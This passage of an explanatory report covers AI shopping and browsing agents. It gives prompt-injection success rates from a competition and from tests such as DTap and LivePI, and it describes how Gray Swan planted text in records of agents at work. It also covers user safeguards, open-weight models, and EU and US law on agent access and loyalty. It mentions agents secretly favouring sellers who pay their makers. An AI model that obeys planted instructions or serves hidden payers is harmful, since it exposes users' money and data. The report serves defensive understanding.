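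The competition's figures are lower partly because it counted every attempt, nearly 600 per participant, and treated an attack as successful only if it also stayed hidden. But participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Neither set of figures measures an ordinary user's chance of suffering an attack, because that also depends on how often their agent encounters one.

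If an agent meets one attack a month, as skilled as those in the competition, the chance that at least one works within a year is about 6% for a model with a 0.5% attack success rate and about 66% for a model with an 8.5% rate. In the competition, a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so users can't rely on general ability alone to choose a safe agent.

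Comparing models is difficult even for specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the testing company Gray Swan added planted text to 85 records of agents at work, at a point an outsider could reach, and replayed each record on the new model. The report urges caution in comparing scores across models because the program that wrote the attacks had trained against Claude models.

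OpenAI says its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" and tells users to review sensitive steps. *LivePI* (2026), another test, concludes that stronger models alone may not fully solve the problem at present. Users can still limit the damage from a successful attack. OpenAI advised users of the old ChatGPT agent to turn off apps they didn't need, avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", and clear the remote browser after sensitive work. Users who follow that advice give up some of the convenience of a browser that stays signed in.

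Confirming each payment also helps, but only if the user notices something is wrong. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An agent that isn't signed in to the user's bank can't send money from it, even if both the user and the agent are fooled.

### What users can do for themselves

A person who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, has many of the powers the maker would otherwise hold. The maker can't withdraw or replace their copy, or cut off their access by closing an account. If the whole agent runs on their own machine, their photographs don't have to leave it.

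The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for sorting pictures, but they are too large for many laptops. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, and many laptops have 16. Smaller models fit, but they are generally less capable, and the owner has to install and update them. A user can rent a computer to run a larger model, but the company renting it out can end the service, though the user can move the same model to another company.

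Running the model at home doesn't stop attackers from manipulating the assistant or websites from blocking it. In the DTap tests, planted instructions succeeded 30.9% of the time against OSS-120B, an open-weight model. That rate was lower than for the GPT models only because OSS-120B could take in less text and missed some of the attacks. Amazon can block a home-made shopping agent as easily as it blocked Muse.

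An off switch requires less effort from the user. It restores the user's control if it really turns the feature off, which is disputed in the Comet lawsuit, and if the ordinary menus are still good enough to use. But it disadvantages people who need the help. For example, a blind user who turns off an agent to protect their privacy goes back to working with a screen reader alone.

Users could change assistants more easily if they could take their data with them. After a year, an assistant may have notes on how its user names folders, which relatives appear in the pictures and what counts as a duplicate. Someone who can move those notes to another assistant depends less on the company that made the first one. But a single file describing a person's habits and family would also be a target for thieves, and another assistant may misinterpret the notes.

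### Law in force

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people obtain a portable copy of personal data they have provided, if a company processes it by automated means based on their consent or a contract. European regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred, so a user could probably take away what they typed but perhaps not the assistant's conclusions about them.

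The Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. They must let users change certain defaults, including those of a designated virtual assistant, and must give rival services free access to the same features of a phone's operating system that their own services use. They must also provide a user's data continuously to another company if the user authorises it. Amazon's marketplace is covered, so a European customer could authorise an assistant to receive their order history. These rules don't clearly give the assistant a right to place an order.

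Another European law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms to design their pages in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It is uncertain whether a design that deceives only a user's agent breaks that rule. Tang and colleagues call for rules that extend such protections to agents.

The United States has no comparable federal law on access for rival assistants. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a privacy switch that doesn't work as labeled. People can also sue, and CNA reports that in 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million, a verdict Google has appealed, for collecting data from users who had switched off tracking. Californians can demand a portable copy of their data, and the state's privacy law doesn't recognize consent that a company obtains through a dark pattern. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision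 is the first from a federal appeals court on agents and websites.

### Proposals

The European Commission has announced a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design more broadly, but it isn't law. In the United States, senators introduced the ACCESS Act in 2019, which addressed many of the issues later raised in the argument over Comet. It would have required large communications platforms, such as social networks, to let users appoint an outside agent to manage their accounts, and it would have forbidden the agent from harming the user for its own benefit. Congress didn't pass the bill. It probably wouldn't have covered Amazon's shop anyway, so a similar law for shopping would have to cover more kinds of platforms.

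A right of access has drawbacks for people who never use an agent. Websites would have to tell legitimate agents from thieves, and a shop that makes less from advertising may charge more for its goods. Lawmakers could reduce the security problem by requiring agents to identify themselves and allowing sites to refuse only those that fail a published test. Somebody would then have to run the test, and small makers of agents might struggle to pay for it.

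The ban on agents enriching themselves is a version of the duty of loyalty that people who act for others, such as lawyers and trustees, often owe. Another American bill, the Data Care Act, would have placed such a duty on online companies in their use of personal data, but it hasn't passed either. If courts go on treating an assistant as a tool, the duty would have to fall on the company that makes or runs it.

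A duty of loyalty would deal most directly with secret payments from sellers, because a maker that hid one would clearly be in breach. The duty is harder to apply when the user's wishes are vague. For example, an agent asked for cheap sparkling water might buy the second-cheapest bottle because the cheapest seller often delivers late. The user may be grateful or annoyed, and a maker that feared a lawsuit could protect itself by having the agent ask the user about every purchase.
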